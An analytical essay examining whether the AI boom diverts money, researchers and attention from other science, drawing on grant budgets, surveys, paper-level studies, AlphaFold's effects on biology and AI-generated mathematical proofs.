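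A category can fall in rank even as its funding grows, if other categories grow faster. Manufacturing rose from tenth to fourth over the same two years, probably helped by the government's interest in defence and domestic production. The American retreat from climate policy could also have reduced investment in clean technology, even without the AI boom.

AI may be helping some energy companies. Data centres need electricity at all hours, and PitchBook and NVCA report that the growth of data centres is moving demand towards nuclear and geothermal power and long-duration storage. A geothermal company may therefore find customers and investors that it wouldn't have had in 2021. A company making cleaner cement doesn't get this benefit and still has to compete for builders and capital.

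### Research inside established companies

Established companies pay for far more research than venture investors do, but AI's effect on their budgets is harder to see. Goldman's estimate covers spending on software and equipment, not the salaries and experiments that make up most research at a drug or chemical company. Companies usually report a single figure for research and development. If a drug company moves $50 million from laboratory work to AI, that figure stays the same.

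Such a change might help or harm its research. AI that picks better molecules to test could make the remaining experiments more productive. But companies also buy AI because they fear being left behind. According to Semafor, Amazon staff have apparently given the company's AI agent unnecessary tasks to raise their usage scores. A research department that did the same would have less money for experiments and gain nothing.

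Technology companies' own research is probably the most exposed to crowding out, because AI takes up so much of their cash and management attention. Google, for example, moved AlphaFold scientists to Gemini. In other industries, researchers could test for crowding out by comparing companies in the same business that spend a lot on AI with those that spend little. If the drug companies that spend heavily on AI were hiring fewer chemists and running fewer trials without finding more drugs, AI would be crowding out their other research, even if their reported research budgets were growing.

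## Are public research grants shifting towards AI?

Public grants pay for much of the research that investors won't fund, such as astronomy and the earliest work on new drugs. A growing share of this money goes to projects that involve AI, but most of those projects belong to other fields and use AI as a tool. American scientists have lost thousands of grants since early 2025, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

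### Medical research that uses AI

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has tracked AI as a separate funding category since fiscal 2019. *National Institutes of Health–Funded Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research, 2019‐2023* (Le, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of active projects in this category rose from 1,229 in 2019 to 3,449 in 2023, and their funding from $0.6 billion to $2.3 billion. After inflation, that is a funding increase of 233%, while the whole NIH budget grew by 12%.

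NIH funding for other medical research grew too. For every $100 the agency had in 2019, it had $112 in 2023. AI's part rose from about $1.60 to $5.30, or about 4.7% of the 2023 budget, and everything else rose from $98.40 to $106.70, an increase of about 8%. AI accounted for roughly 30% of the growth, so if its funding had stayed flat, other research could have had at most $3.70 more.

Most of the AI projects are medical research, and even that small loss comes from counting them as if they weren't. In *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) used a language model to read the abstracts of 58,746 NIH projects from fiscal 2025 and identify those that developed or applied AI in a substantial way. They found 9,363, or 15.9%. About half of those concerned cancer, ageing or mental health.

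The 4.7% is a share of money and the 15.9% a share of projects, and the two studies define AI differently, so AI's share probably didn't triple in two years. Nananukul and Kejriwal used a language model because biomedical abstracts mix the vocabulary of statistics, bioinformatics and AI, which makes a simple keyword search unreliable. But the model seems to have made similar errors, since the uses of AI it listed include "Bioinformatics for gene expression analysis" and "Cells".

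A small error rate can change the result a lot. Suppose the model found every real AI project but also wrongly included 5% of the others. If p is the true share of AI projects, then:

p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.159

This gives a true share of 11.5%, so more than a quarter of the projects the model counted as AI would be unrelated to AI. Sorting AI projects by what they do is also difficult. *Translatability Analysis of National Institutes of Health–Funded Biomedical Research* (Eweje, Byun and colleagues, 2022) grouped 16,629 NIH awards by how they used AI, and a quarter didn't fit any clear group.

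The average AI project received $675,129, 13.4% more than the average for other projects. Nananukul and Kejriwal see this as a sign that the NIH favours AI. But AI projects that combine large data sets averaged $815,884, and such projects may cost more whatever method they use. To show favouritism, a study would have to compare projects of similar size and type, including rejected ones.

The European Research Council, which funds basic research for the EU, also counts very different AI projects together. For its own *AI in Science* report (2023), it searched 14,829 projects for any that developed, used or studied AI. It found 1,048, or about 7%, worth more than €2 billion since 2007, according to ERA Portal Austria's *New report highlights ERC funding on AI research* (2024). They include 238 on health and 219 on climate, energy and related subjects.

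Trends in wording have become harder to interpret since 2022, because many researchers now write proposals with the help of language models. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) examines 221,425 funded abstracts from American and British agencies for words that these models overuse. Such words can be common even in proposals that have nothing to do with AI.

Applicants adapt their wording to politics as well as to fashions such as AI. The share of National Science Foundation (NSF) grants that mention diversity, equity and inclusion fell from 34% in 2022 to 9% in 2025, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001*. Some of that research has lost its funding, but some applicants probably proposed the same research without using those terms.

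### More AI within the same budgets

The NSF publishes its planned AI spending across all fields. The table combines figures from its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* budget chapter, its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) and the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). The totals exclude a proposed $900 million Antarctic research ship and other money outside the annual budget.

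| Fiscal year | AI ($ million) | Whole NSF ($ million) | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 636 | 9,060 | 7% |
| 2025 | 965 | 8,826 | 11% |
| 2026, White House request | 655 | 3,903 | 17% |
| 2026, enacted by Congress | Not yet set in April 2026 | 8,750 | – |
| 2027, White House request | 655 | 3,963 | 17% |

AI funding rose by 52%, or $330 million, between 2024 and 2025, even though total funding fell slightly. That looks like a clear case of crowding out, because funding for other research must have fallen by more than $330 million.

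However, the budgets of the NSF's directorates, which each fund a group of fields, hardly changed. Biology went from $790 million to $795 million, engineering from $741 million to $738 million, and mathematics and physical sciences from $1,554 million to $1,548 million. The budget of the computing directorate, which provided over half of the NSF's AI funding in 2024, fell 6%.

The extra AI money therefore didn't come from moving large sums out of biology or physics. Either more biologists and physicists won grants for projects that use AI, or the NSF applied the AI label to more of the work it already funded. Some relabelling seems likely, because funding labelled as quantum research rose by 59% in the same year and biotechnology by 17%, and one project can count under several labels. A biologist who doesn't use AI may still have lost a grant to one who does, but the directorate's total wouldn't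 show this.

### What the White House requested

For fiscal 2026, the White House asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by 57% and the NIH's by about 39%. The proposal "maintains funding for research in artificial intelligence and quantum information science", according to a White House factsheet quoted in Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025).

AI funding at the NSF would have risen by 3% compared with 2024, while the biology directorate would have lost 72% of its budget and the computing directorate 65%. AI's share of the computing directorate's budget would have risen from 35% to 82%. The directorate's other computer science research, such as work on networks and databases, would have lost about 90% of its funding.

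Congress rejected nearly all of this. It gave the NIH 1% more than in 2025 and the NSF 3% less, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. The NSF still received more than twice what the White House had requested.

The White House then proposed similar cuts for 2027, including 47% to NASA's science programmes and 28% to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026). The Council of Graduate Schools' *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026) lists a proposed $41.2 billion for the NIH. This is 13–16% less than in 2026, depending on what the 2026 total includes.

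This time the request protects AI only partly. It again proposes $655 million for AI at the NSF, but that is now a 32% cut because AI funding grew so much in 2025. The NSF as a whole would lose 55% and make about 2,900 competitive awards, down from 7,400 in 2025. An applicant's chance of success would fall from 19% to 8%. As with the 2026 request, congressional committees have proposed far smaller cuts to the NSF, or none.

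The proposal for the Department of Energy looks more like a trade-off between AI and other science. According to *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*, a summary from Duke University, the budget of the department's Office of Science would fall 13% to $7.3 billion. The department would also create an office for AI and quantum technology and spend $1.2 billion on seven AI supercomputers at two national laboratories.

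If the $1.2 billion comes out of the $7.3 billion, the office would have $6.1 billion for everything else, 27% less than its entire current budget. Other fields could recover some of the loss as computing time through the department's Genesis Mission, but a chemist who loses funding for an experiment can't necessarily replace that experiment with supercomputer time.

### Did AI cause the cuts?

Protecting AI in a shrinking budget deepens the cuts to everything else, but this effect was fairly small in the 2026 request. If AI at the NSF had been cut by the same 57% as the whole agency, it would have received $274 million instead of $655 million. The $381 million difference would have reduced the cut to everything else from 61% to 57%. AI's protection therefore accounts for about 7% of what other research would have lost.

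The NSF's AI research would have gained about $20 million while the agency as a whole lost $5.2 billion, so the administration clearly wasn't cutting the agency to pay for its AI research.

Officials have given other reasons for the cuts. *U.S. Budget Cuts Are Robbing Early-Career Scientists of Their Future*, an article in Scientific American, quotes an NIH representative as saying that the agency was ending funding "not aligned with NIH and HHS priorities" (HHS is the health department). In June 2025, a federal judge ruled hundreds of these terminations illegal. The NSF plans to close its directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences, which would save $150 million.

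The NIH cancelled 2,291 active projects in 2025 and froze another 1,534, according to *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira et al., 2026). Scientific American later reported that the NSF ended about $1 billion of grants.

A change in how agencies pay for grants has also reduced the number of new ones. The government used to pay for a five-year grant one year at a time, but under a policy called forward funding, it pays the whole sum at the start. Suppose an agency has $100 million a year and each grant costs $1 million a year for five years. If it pays year by year, it can support 100 grants at once, 20 of them new each year. In the first year that it pays for all new grants upfront, the 80 continuing grants still take $80 million, and the remaining $20 million covers only four new grants at $5 million each.

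In the first year of forward funding, the agency still owes $80 million on the 80 older grants. It has $20 million left, and each new grant now costs $5 million, so it can make only four. The number of new grants falls by 80% even though the budget is the same and no money has moved to AI. Once the agency has paid off the old grants, it can make 20 new ones a year again.

NIH spending had largely caught up by the end of fiscal 2025, but the agency funded about 3,500 fewer grants than its average over the previous decade. By April 2026, it had made about 10,000 awards in fiscal 2026, compared with around 18,000 by the same point in earlier years. Some of that gap may also have closed later in the year.

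The economist Scott Wallsten objects to the budget proposals because they favour AI research over other science. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Want AI Leadership?*, he argues that governments should fund what companies won't, and technology companies were already expected to spend over $300 billion on AI in 2025. He adds that AI grew out of fields that seemed unrelated to it. Reinforcement learning, for example, began with psychologists' experiments on training animals with rewards.

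Computer scientists Rebecca Willett and Henry Hoffmann argue in the University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *Federal budget cuts threaten to decimate America's AI superiority* that the cuts would also harm AI. They estimate that the federal government spends well under $4 billion a year on AI research. AI research has also depended on data from publicly funded biologists, such as the protein structures that DeepMind used to develop AlphaFold. If Wallsten, Willett and Hoffmann are right, cutting biology to protect AI may slow AI down too.

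### Young scientists' plans

The disruption has changed what young scientists want to do. In *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in American biomedical laboratories in March 2025. They had assembled the sample for a study of laboratory management, so they hadn't selected people for their views on science policy. They received 916 complete responses from 770 laboratories, a response rate of 8.3%.

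The survey asked how respondents felt at the time and how they had felt six months earlier.

| | Six months earlier (recalled) | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to stay in academia | 66% | 44% |
| Likely to stay in the United States | 93% | 72% |
| Satisfied with having pursued a PhD, or neutral | 92% | 76% |

The earlier figures depend on memory, and people who are worried now may remember the past as better than it was. Azoulay and colleagues checked this for 262 respondents who had also been asked about their satisfaction with their PhD in interviews before the end of 2024. The Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026) reports that the comparison showed no sign of this bias. The check covered only that question, so respondents may still have misremembered how likely they were to stay in academia. People who were upset may also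 have been more willing to reply.

*Young scientists in US reconsider their future* (Feder, 2026) reports that the changes were similar in laboratories with secure and insecure funding. This suggests that respondents were reacting to the general outlook for American science as well as to the loss of their own laboratory's grants. A study of departures only among people whose grants had ended would therefore miss much of the effect.

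Feder reports that the share likely to stay in the country fell by about 31 points among respondents with American undergraduate degrees and 16 points among those with foreign ones. Those figures may be the wrong way round. About 39% of respondents had foreign degrees, so the figures as reported would give an overall fall of about 25 points. Swapping them gives 22, much closer to the 21 that the survey found. A larger fall among those with foreign degrees would also make sense because visa problems would affect foreign researchers more.

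None of the three questions mentioned AI, so respondents who were no longer likely to stay in academia might have been thinking of a drug company, a hospital or an AI developer. The answers also don't measure how many people left, since many who consider leaving end up staying.

### Leaving the country

Among physics PhDs who graduated in 2024–25, 29% of non-citizens left the United States, up from 16% the year before, and 12% of citizens left, up from 9%. Enrolment in American physics doctorates fell by 8% in autumn 2025, and early figures suggest a further drop of 13–18% in autumn 2026, mostly because fewer foreign students came. With fewer arrivals, AI companies will have to hire more of their staff from American laboratories.

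No national count covers all fields. Marine scientist Halley Froehlich cited delayed federal grants and worries about the future as reasons for moving from California to Finland, according to Fortune's *'I don't think here is our home anymore'* (2026). A White House spokesperson replied that President Trump was "ending waste" and funding "real science".

Froehlich left the United States but still studies seafood and climate change, so marine science did not lose a researcher. A count of people leaving American universities would include her in the same total as a marine scientist who joined OpenAI.

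### Departures with two causes

Since 2025, many scientists have had two simultaneous reasons to leave their fields. The invented figures below show the percentage of researchers in four fields who leave within two years.

| | Funding stable | Funding cut |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies recruit few people | 4% | 9% |
| AI companies recruit many people | 7% | 15% |

AI recruitment alone raises the departure rate by 3 percentage points, and funding cuts alone raise it by 5. Together they raise it by 11, which is 3 more than the sum of their separate effects. Those 3 points represent people who would have stayed if only one had happened, such as a physicist who turns down offers from an AI company until her grant ends.

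AI would account for 6 points of the rise in departures in a study of the two fields with funding cuts, and the cuts would account for 8 points in a study of the two fields where AI companies recruit heavily. Both estimates would be correct, but they add up to 14 points, when departures had risen by only 11.

Few American fields have had stable funding since early 2025, which makes recent data harder to interpret. The clearest American evidence would come from 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT's release but before the cuts, when grant terminations couldn't explain a rise in departures to AI companies. But AI companies have spent much more since then, so those years may understate their current effect.

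### Britain and Belgium

Britain has had no cuts on the scale proposed in the United States. UKRI, the main British funder, expects its budget to reach almost £10 billion a year by 2030, according to its *2026 budget allocations*. AI's share of that budget is still due to rise, from about 1.5% in 2026–27 to about 4% in 2029–30. Over that period, annual funding for AI research will grow from £143 million to £397 million, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas*.

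AI's extra £254 million would be at least a third of the growth in UKRI's budget over those years. Funding for curiosity-driven research, where scientists choose their own topics, will stay at roughly £3.65 billion a year. At 2% inflation, that sum would lose about 6% of its value by 2029–30.

UKRI's plans for government priorities look even more like a trade-off between AI and the other priorities. Total spending on these priorities will rise by £252 million, from £1.924 billion to £2.176 billion. AI's increase is slightly larger than that, so the others together will receive slightly less than before, even without adjusting for inflation.

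UKRI's AI programme is taking money from other research if the government would have given UKRI the same total without it. If ministers agreed to a larger budget because they wanted more AI research, other fields might never have received that money.

The total for the AI budget also depends on what it includes. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* gives a total of £1.6 billion over four years, whereas steady growth from £143 million to £397 million would add up to only about £1.1 billion. The larger figure includes work that UKRI will do for the science ministry. UKRI also plans to invest in the mathematics, computer science and engineering behind AI, so some of the money may go to mathematicians who don't consider themselves AI researchers.

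Some British fields face cuts. Times Higher Education's *More 'tough decisions' on science spending to come* (2026) reports that UKRI has paused several grant programmes and that the council that funds physics and astronomy must make large savings. Spending on AI may be one reason, but that council also runs large laboratories, and higher running costs could force it to make savings even without any increase in AI funding.

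The Belgian funder F.R.S.-FNRS, which lets researchers propose any topic in most of its programmes, also found a growing presence of AI between 2016 and 2025. Scientists therefore seem to be turning to AI even where funders haven't set aside money for it, although some may hope that reviewers will like it.

The Belgian analysis covers both submitted and funded proposals, which could help separate these explanations. If, for example, AI rose from 10% to 20% of both proposals and awards, the change would have come from the applicants. If it rose to 20% of proposals but 30% of awards, either reviewers favoured AI or the AI proposals were better, and proposals on other subjects would have had a lower chance of success.

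## Does AI give other fields more than it takes?

A field that loses researchers to AI can still benefit overall if AI makes the remaining researchers productive enough. The productivity gain required is easy to calculate and often small. The actual gain is harder to measure because scientists who use AI differ from those who don't, and some of the gain would have occurred without the boom.

### The break-even condition

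Treat a field's output as its number of researchers multiplied by the output of each. If a fraction f of them leave, total output stays the same only if the others raise their own output by a fraction g, where:

(1 − f)(1 + g) = 1, so g = f / (1 − f)

| Researchers lost | Productivity gain needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 11.1% |
| 25% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 100% |

In the earlier examples, physics was about 1–4% smaller after four years, so it would need gains from AI of about the same size to offset the loss. That seems easy to achieve, but the formula leaves out several things that could raise the required gain.

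The 11% figure is correct only if all researchers are equally productive. If the 10% who leave had produced 25% of the field's output, the others would have to become 33% more productive to make up the loss. AI may also be a poor substitute for the best researchers. In Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's model (*Genius on Demand*, 2025), exceptional people initially specialise in the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest.

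The formula also leaves out training. A professor who leaves might have supervised ten more doctoral students. Better software may help her colleagues make up for the papers she would have written, but they can't necessarily take on her students as well.

The time experiments take also limits how much AI can speed up laboratory research. If data analysis takes up 10% of a project's time and AI makes it instant, a laboratory can finish only about 11% more projects a year, because the experiments still take as long as before.

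### Do scientists who use AI produce more?

The broadest evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* in 2026. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop much of AI itself.

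The researchers trained a language model called BERT to recognise papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts. It identified 310,957, or 0.75% of the total. Tested against a sample that experts had labelled by hand, the model had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the proportion of identified papers that used AI with the proportion of AI papers that the model found. The model can't detect AI use that the title and abstract don't mention, so some of the supposed non-users probably use AI too.

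Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for those who didn't. In physics, AI users received 183 citations a year and non-users 51, according to Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026).

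A gap like this could appear even if AI had no effect on how many papers scientists write. Hao and colleagues classify scientists by whether they have published an AI-assisted paper, and people who write more papers have more chances to do so. If 900 scientists wrote one paper each, 100 wrote ten each, and every paper had a 1% chance of involving AI, about nine people in the first group and ten in the second would count as AI users. The users would average 5.6 papers each and everyone else 1.8, a ratio of about three.

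Rich laboratories are also more likely to have the money for both a programmer and extra experiments. Hao and colleagues tried to account for such differences by comparing AI users with non-users whose early careers were similar. If two chemists start with equally good records and the one who adopts AI then pulls ahead, her earlier ability is less likely to be the reason. AI users kept their advantage in this comparison.

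Matching can't remove differences that appear later, such as a large grant that pays for both AI work and other papers. Hao and colleagues accept that they can't fully establish cause, and the true effect is probably well below threefold.

A smaller effect could still matter if enough researchers use AI. If AI makes its users 50% more productive and 5% of a field uses it, average productivity rises by 2.5%, enough to offset the loss of about 2.4% of the field's researchers. If half the field uses it, average productivity rises by 25%, which would offset a loss of 20%.

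AI-assisted papers also had smaller teams, averaging 1.99 junior scientists instead of 2.89 and 3.58 established ones instead of 4.01, or 19% fewer people per paper. If AI caused the whole difference, output per person would rise by 24%. But computational projects may always have needed fewer people than laboratory ones. And if AI does replace junior researchers, a field that employs fewer of them now will have fewer experienced scientists in fifteen years.

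Universities may not need the most sought-after AI experts to benefit from AI research. *Translating AI into scientific impact* (Tan, Chen and Bu, 2026) found that papers outside computer science tend to receive more citations if they draw on AI research, although the benefit varies widely between fields. Institutions with intermediate AI expertise had the largest proportional gains, while those with the most expertise attracted more of their readers from AI itself.

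### Narrower topics

AI-assisted papers also cover a narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues used software to map papers so that those on similar subjects lie close together, then sampled batches and measured how wide an area each covered. The median area was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. They found the same pattern in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. The main reason seems to be that AI users favour subjects with plenty of data.

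The 4.63% figure compares papers that use AI with papers that don't. Only 0.75% of papers use AI, so science as a whole is unlikely to have narrowed by that much. A field narrows if AI projects replace more varied ones. For example, geology would cover fewer topics if a geologist gave up studying a poorly recorded fault to analyse a huge earthquake catalogue, but not if she did both.

Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same earlier work cited each other 22% less often when that work had used AI. They call the result "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular topic without building on each other's results. Some of them may be duplicating work, as in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model of crowded research problems. The gap may also arise because a useful AI method attracts people from unrelated subjects, who have little reason to cite each other. The papers that cited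 AI work did cover a slightly wider range of subjects.

*When AI Meets Science* likewise found AI-supported research concentrated in very few topics, most of them closely tied to computer science and conventional statistics. In most fields, journals retracted AI-supported papers at substantially higher rates than other papers. Retracted papers add little to knowledge, so counting papers overstates what AI contributes.

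### What AlphaFold did for biology

AlphaFold allows a better test of cause and effect because biologists gained access to hundreds of thousands of its predicted protein structures almost all at once, in July 2021. Working out one structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that laboratories solved about as many protein structures after AlphaFold's predictions became available as before, which suggests that the predictions did not replace experiments. Structural biologists used them to make their experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, the measurements are much easier to interpret if the researcher can start from a similar structure. For proteins without a close relative among the known structures, AlphaFold now supplies that starting point more than half the time.

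Biologists who study protein function seem to have gained more. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold with proteins that already had one, for which a prediction added little. Papers about the first group rose 16–25% relative to the second, and 35–40% by 2024. Kellogg Insight gives the example of a team studying reproduction in zebrafish, which had identified a key protein but lacked the expertise to work out its structure.

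This result shows that research changed direction, but not necessarily that the total increased. Suppose biologists wrote 1,000 papers a year about each group of proteins, then switched to 1,091 about the first group and 909 about the second. That would be a 20% relative rise with no extra research.

Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold has led experimenters towards unfamiliar proteins. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) compared proteins by how much of their structure AlphaFold predicted confidently. A confident prediction of the whole structure increased the number of new experimental structures by 41% and, for proteins that laboratories had already studied, the number of follow-up structures by 64%. It did not increase the number of first structures, and structures with novel folds became less common. Future AI systems will learn from these experiments,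 so their training data may be less varied.

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Before AlphaFold, the share of structural work on novel proteins was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The fall then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the old trend had continued.

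Some of this conflict comes from definitions. Sun and colleagues sort proteins into groups that share about 70% of their sequence, and count a new structure as novel if nobody had published one from the same group more than a year earlier. A protein 60% similar to a solved one could therefore count as novel by their measure even if it is close to existing knowledge by Mohnen and Gans's measure. The 41% increase is also compatible with Hill and Stein's steady total, because laboratories may have moved from proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly to ones it predicts well.

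The most favourable figures come from an Innovation Growth Lab study. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the lab kept control of the methods and the report. The study found that researchers who use AlphaFold submit over 40% more novel experimental structures (cited in Google DeepMind, 2025), but these researchers chose to use AlphaFold and may have been more productive anyway. It also found that work building on AlphaFold was 22.6–34.2% more likely to be cited in a patent, about the same as for other leading advances (Innovation Growth Lab, 2025).

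Lu and colleagues also counted new ideas in structural biology. New ideas surged with improvements in cryo-electron microscopy, which takes images of frozen proteins, and then declined. They rose again from late 2018, when the first version of AlphaFold appeared, but reached a much lower peak before declining again. The number of ideas in use grew more strongly, probably because AlphaFold let biologists return to questions they had been unable to answer.

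The later decline is weak evidence that AI exhausts a field. New ideas also declined after the advance in microscopy, which wasn't an AI breakthrough, and they have been rising again since 2024.

### Results that AI companies produce themselves

In mathematics and theoretical computer science, AI companies have begun producing research results themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. The company withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. About 45% of the papers included proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which works on such proofs.

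In November, OpenAI followed this with a proof about how fast computers can multiply large grids of numbers, a question researchers had worked on for decades. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the number of steps grows as the grid's width to the power of 2.25. The same month, a start-up using an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on certain problems. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers it is named after, reports that human experts have checked and understood the proof.

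The break-even condition leaves out such gains because it assumes that a field's own researchers produce all of its results. If N researchers produce A results each and AI companies add M, the total, NA + M, can rise even if N falls and A stays the same. Dozens of leading mathematicians could leave for AI companies, as Jacob Tsimerman has, and mathematics could still gain theorems faster than before.

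But mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true and what else follows from it. If an expert needed 20 hours to read each of the 722 manuscripts, reading them all would take about eight years of full-time work. A computer can confirm that a proof is correct, but people still have to decide which results matter and teach them to students. Each mathematician who leaves makes the backlog of manuscripts harder to clear.

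Theoretical computer scientists already have more papers to assess. STOC, one of their main conferences, received about 800 submissions for each of its previous two editions and lists 1,665 for 2027. Its programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and now requires a video of an author explaining each submission.

AI companies also choose which problems to work on. A company may stop proving theorems once it has demonstrated its model or needs the computers for paying customers. A university mathematics department is less likely to stop for such reasons.

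### Fields that depend on experiments

Mathematics is probably close to the best case for AI, because a proof needs no laboratory. Drug discovery is a harder case. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to particular proteins, an early step towards a new drug. They found that in the three years after AlphaFold's release, there was no relative increase in these tests for proteins whose structures had been unknown.

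That estimate is imprecise, and drug companies often don't publish their tests. But a plausible reason for the delay is that a protein's shape doesn't show whether the protein causes a disease, and biologists need experiments on cells and animals to find out. Some of the extra basic research on these proteins concerns disease, so drug discovery may follow later.

Trials in people take longer still. If a drug needs four years of work before trials and six years of trials, halving the first stage with AI cuts the total by only 20%, from ten years to eight. Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, entered its final stage of trials in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

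AI could help more by reducing failures. In the Protein Structure Initiative, an American programme that ran from 2000 to 2017, fewer than 3% of the selected proteins had a published structure by the end, according to Mohnen and Gans. If better predictions had raised that to 6%, the same laboratories could have produced twice as many structures without running any experiment faster. If 15 of every 100 drugs that enter trials won approval instead of 10, patients would get 50% more new drugs from the same number of trials. Too few AI-discovered drugs have finished late-stage trials to show whether AI is raising the approval rate.

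### Safe questions or new ones?

How AI affects which questions researchers choose may depend on how capable it is. In *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, Gans (2025) represents knowledge as points on a line, each a question with a known answer. Nearby questions have similar answers, so people can guess well near a known point and less well further away. AI can perfectly answer any question between two known points if the distance between them is within its range, but it doesn't help at all if they are further apart.

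Take a drug whose effects researchers have tested at doses up to 50 mg. They must decide how much higher the next test should go. Without AI, the value of a step of d mg beyond the highest known dose is:

V(d) = d − d² / (6q)

Here q is the greatest uncertainty at which people are still willing to act, and the formula applies to steps of up to 3q. If AI's range covers the step, the step is worth the full d because AI can fill in every dose in between. The table assumes that q is 10 and that tests cost almost nothing.

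| AI's range | Best step | Value of the step |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30 mg | 15 |
| 10 mg | 30 mg | 15 |
| 20 mg | 20 mg | 20 |
| 40 mg | 40 mg | 40 |

Researchers ignore the weak AI because a 10 mg step would be worth only 10. With the moderate AI, they take a shorter step than they would without it, so that the AI can fill the gap. Only the strong AI leads them to test a more distant dose. If research is expensive enough, no AI leads them to take a shorter step.

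Gans considers the shorter step an efficiency gain because it is worth 20 instead of 15. In this model, less novel research can therefore be more useful. Mohnen and Gans's findings about AlphaFold resemble the middle case, because laboratories did more work close to what they already knew.

The model assumes that AI only fills gaps between known answers. That describes AlphaFold fairly well, but not a system that proves conjectures nobody had been able to prove.

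Sun and colleagues propose a different rule, in which researchers move toward the problems where AI raises the chance of success by the largest proportion. Suppose AI raises that chance from 80% to 88% for familiar proteins and from 10% to 20% for unfamiliar ones. The chance rises by a tenth for familiar proteins but doubles for unfamiliar ones, so some researchers will switch to the unfamiliar ones. An AI tool that helped mainly with familiar proteins would draw researchers toward those instead.

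Companies may respond differently from university scientists. In Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci's *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), AI can first encourage companies to attempt radical inventions and later push them back towards small improvements, the reverse of Gans's order. AI makes distant ideas easier to combine, but it also helps competitors overtake each invention sooner, so a risky breakthrough earns profits for less time.

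### Gains from AI and gains from the boom

Much of the measured benefit comes from AI that existed before the boom. AlphaFold's predictions came out more than a year before ChatGPT. The methods Hao and colleagues found most often in scientific papers include support vector machines and principal component analysis, statistical techniques that are decades old and often run on an ordinary computer.

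The losses that the boom causes in other fields should be weighed only against the gains that the boom itself causes. Suppose AI tools make a field's researchers 15% more productive, but the tools available without the boom would have made them 10% more productive. If the field also loses 6% of its researchers to the boom, its output is 0.94 × 1.15, or about 1.08 times its old level. That is almost 2% less than the field would have produced without the boom, when its output would have been 1.10 times the old level.

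The recent proofs are more plausibly a gain from the boom, because they came from companies that spend enormous sums developing models. But a somewhat smaller boom might have produced most of them. Much of the spending pays for computers that serve customers, so the last $100 billion may add far less to mathematics than the first.

The boom may also bring forward tools that would have arrived anyway. Suppose it gives a field a tool four years early, and the tool raises output by 10%. The field gains 40% of one year's output. If the boom also leaves the field 2% smaller for 30 years, it loses 60% of a year's output. The field would gain overall if the tool arrived seven years early, or if AI companies took fewer people.

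AI also helps some subjects more than others, so the fields that gain may not be the ones that lose. A physics group may lose its best programmers to an AI company and still have to wait years for a new detector. A biology group with large datasets and few staff AI companies want to hire may gain much more than it loses.

A useful study would compare fields that lose similar shares of their young researchers to AI companies but differ in how much AI tools help them. If AI's benefits make up for the losses, output should hold up in the fields where the tools help most and fall behind in the others. The study would need a better measure of output than the number of papers, because language models have made papers much easier to write.

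## What does this mean for differential technological development?

When a field loses researchers to AI, its results come later than they otherwise would. Usually this only means a longer wait, but the order of results matters when some research protects people from dangers that other research creates. Differential technological development is the attempt to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. The AI boom could unintentionally change which arrive first.

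### Steering the order

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) proposed differential technological development in *Existential Risks*, a paper about disasters that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He argued that it is probably impossible to ban a profitable technology completely if developing it needs no rare materials or large factories. A ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer can work despite some cheating, since a little cheating does little harm, but a single breach of a ban on machines that copy themselves could be fatal.

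Even then, people can influence how fast each technology develops, and so which comes first. In biology, Bostrom wanted faster work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and slower work on biological weapons.

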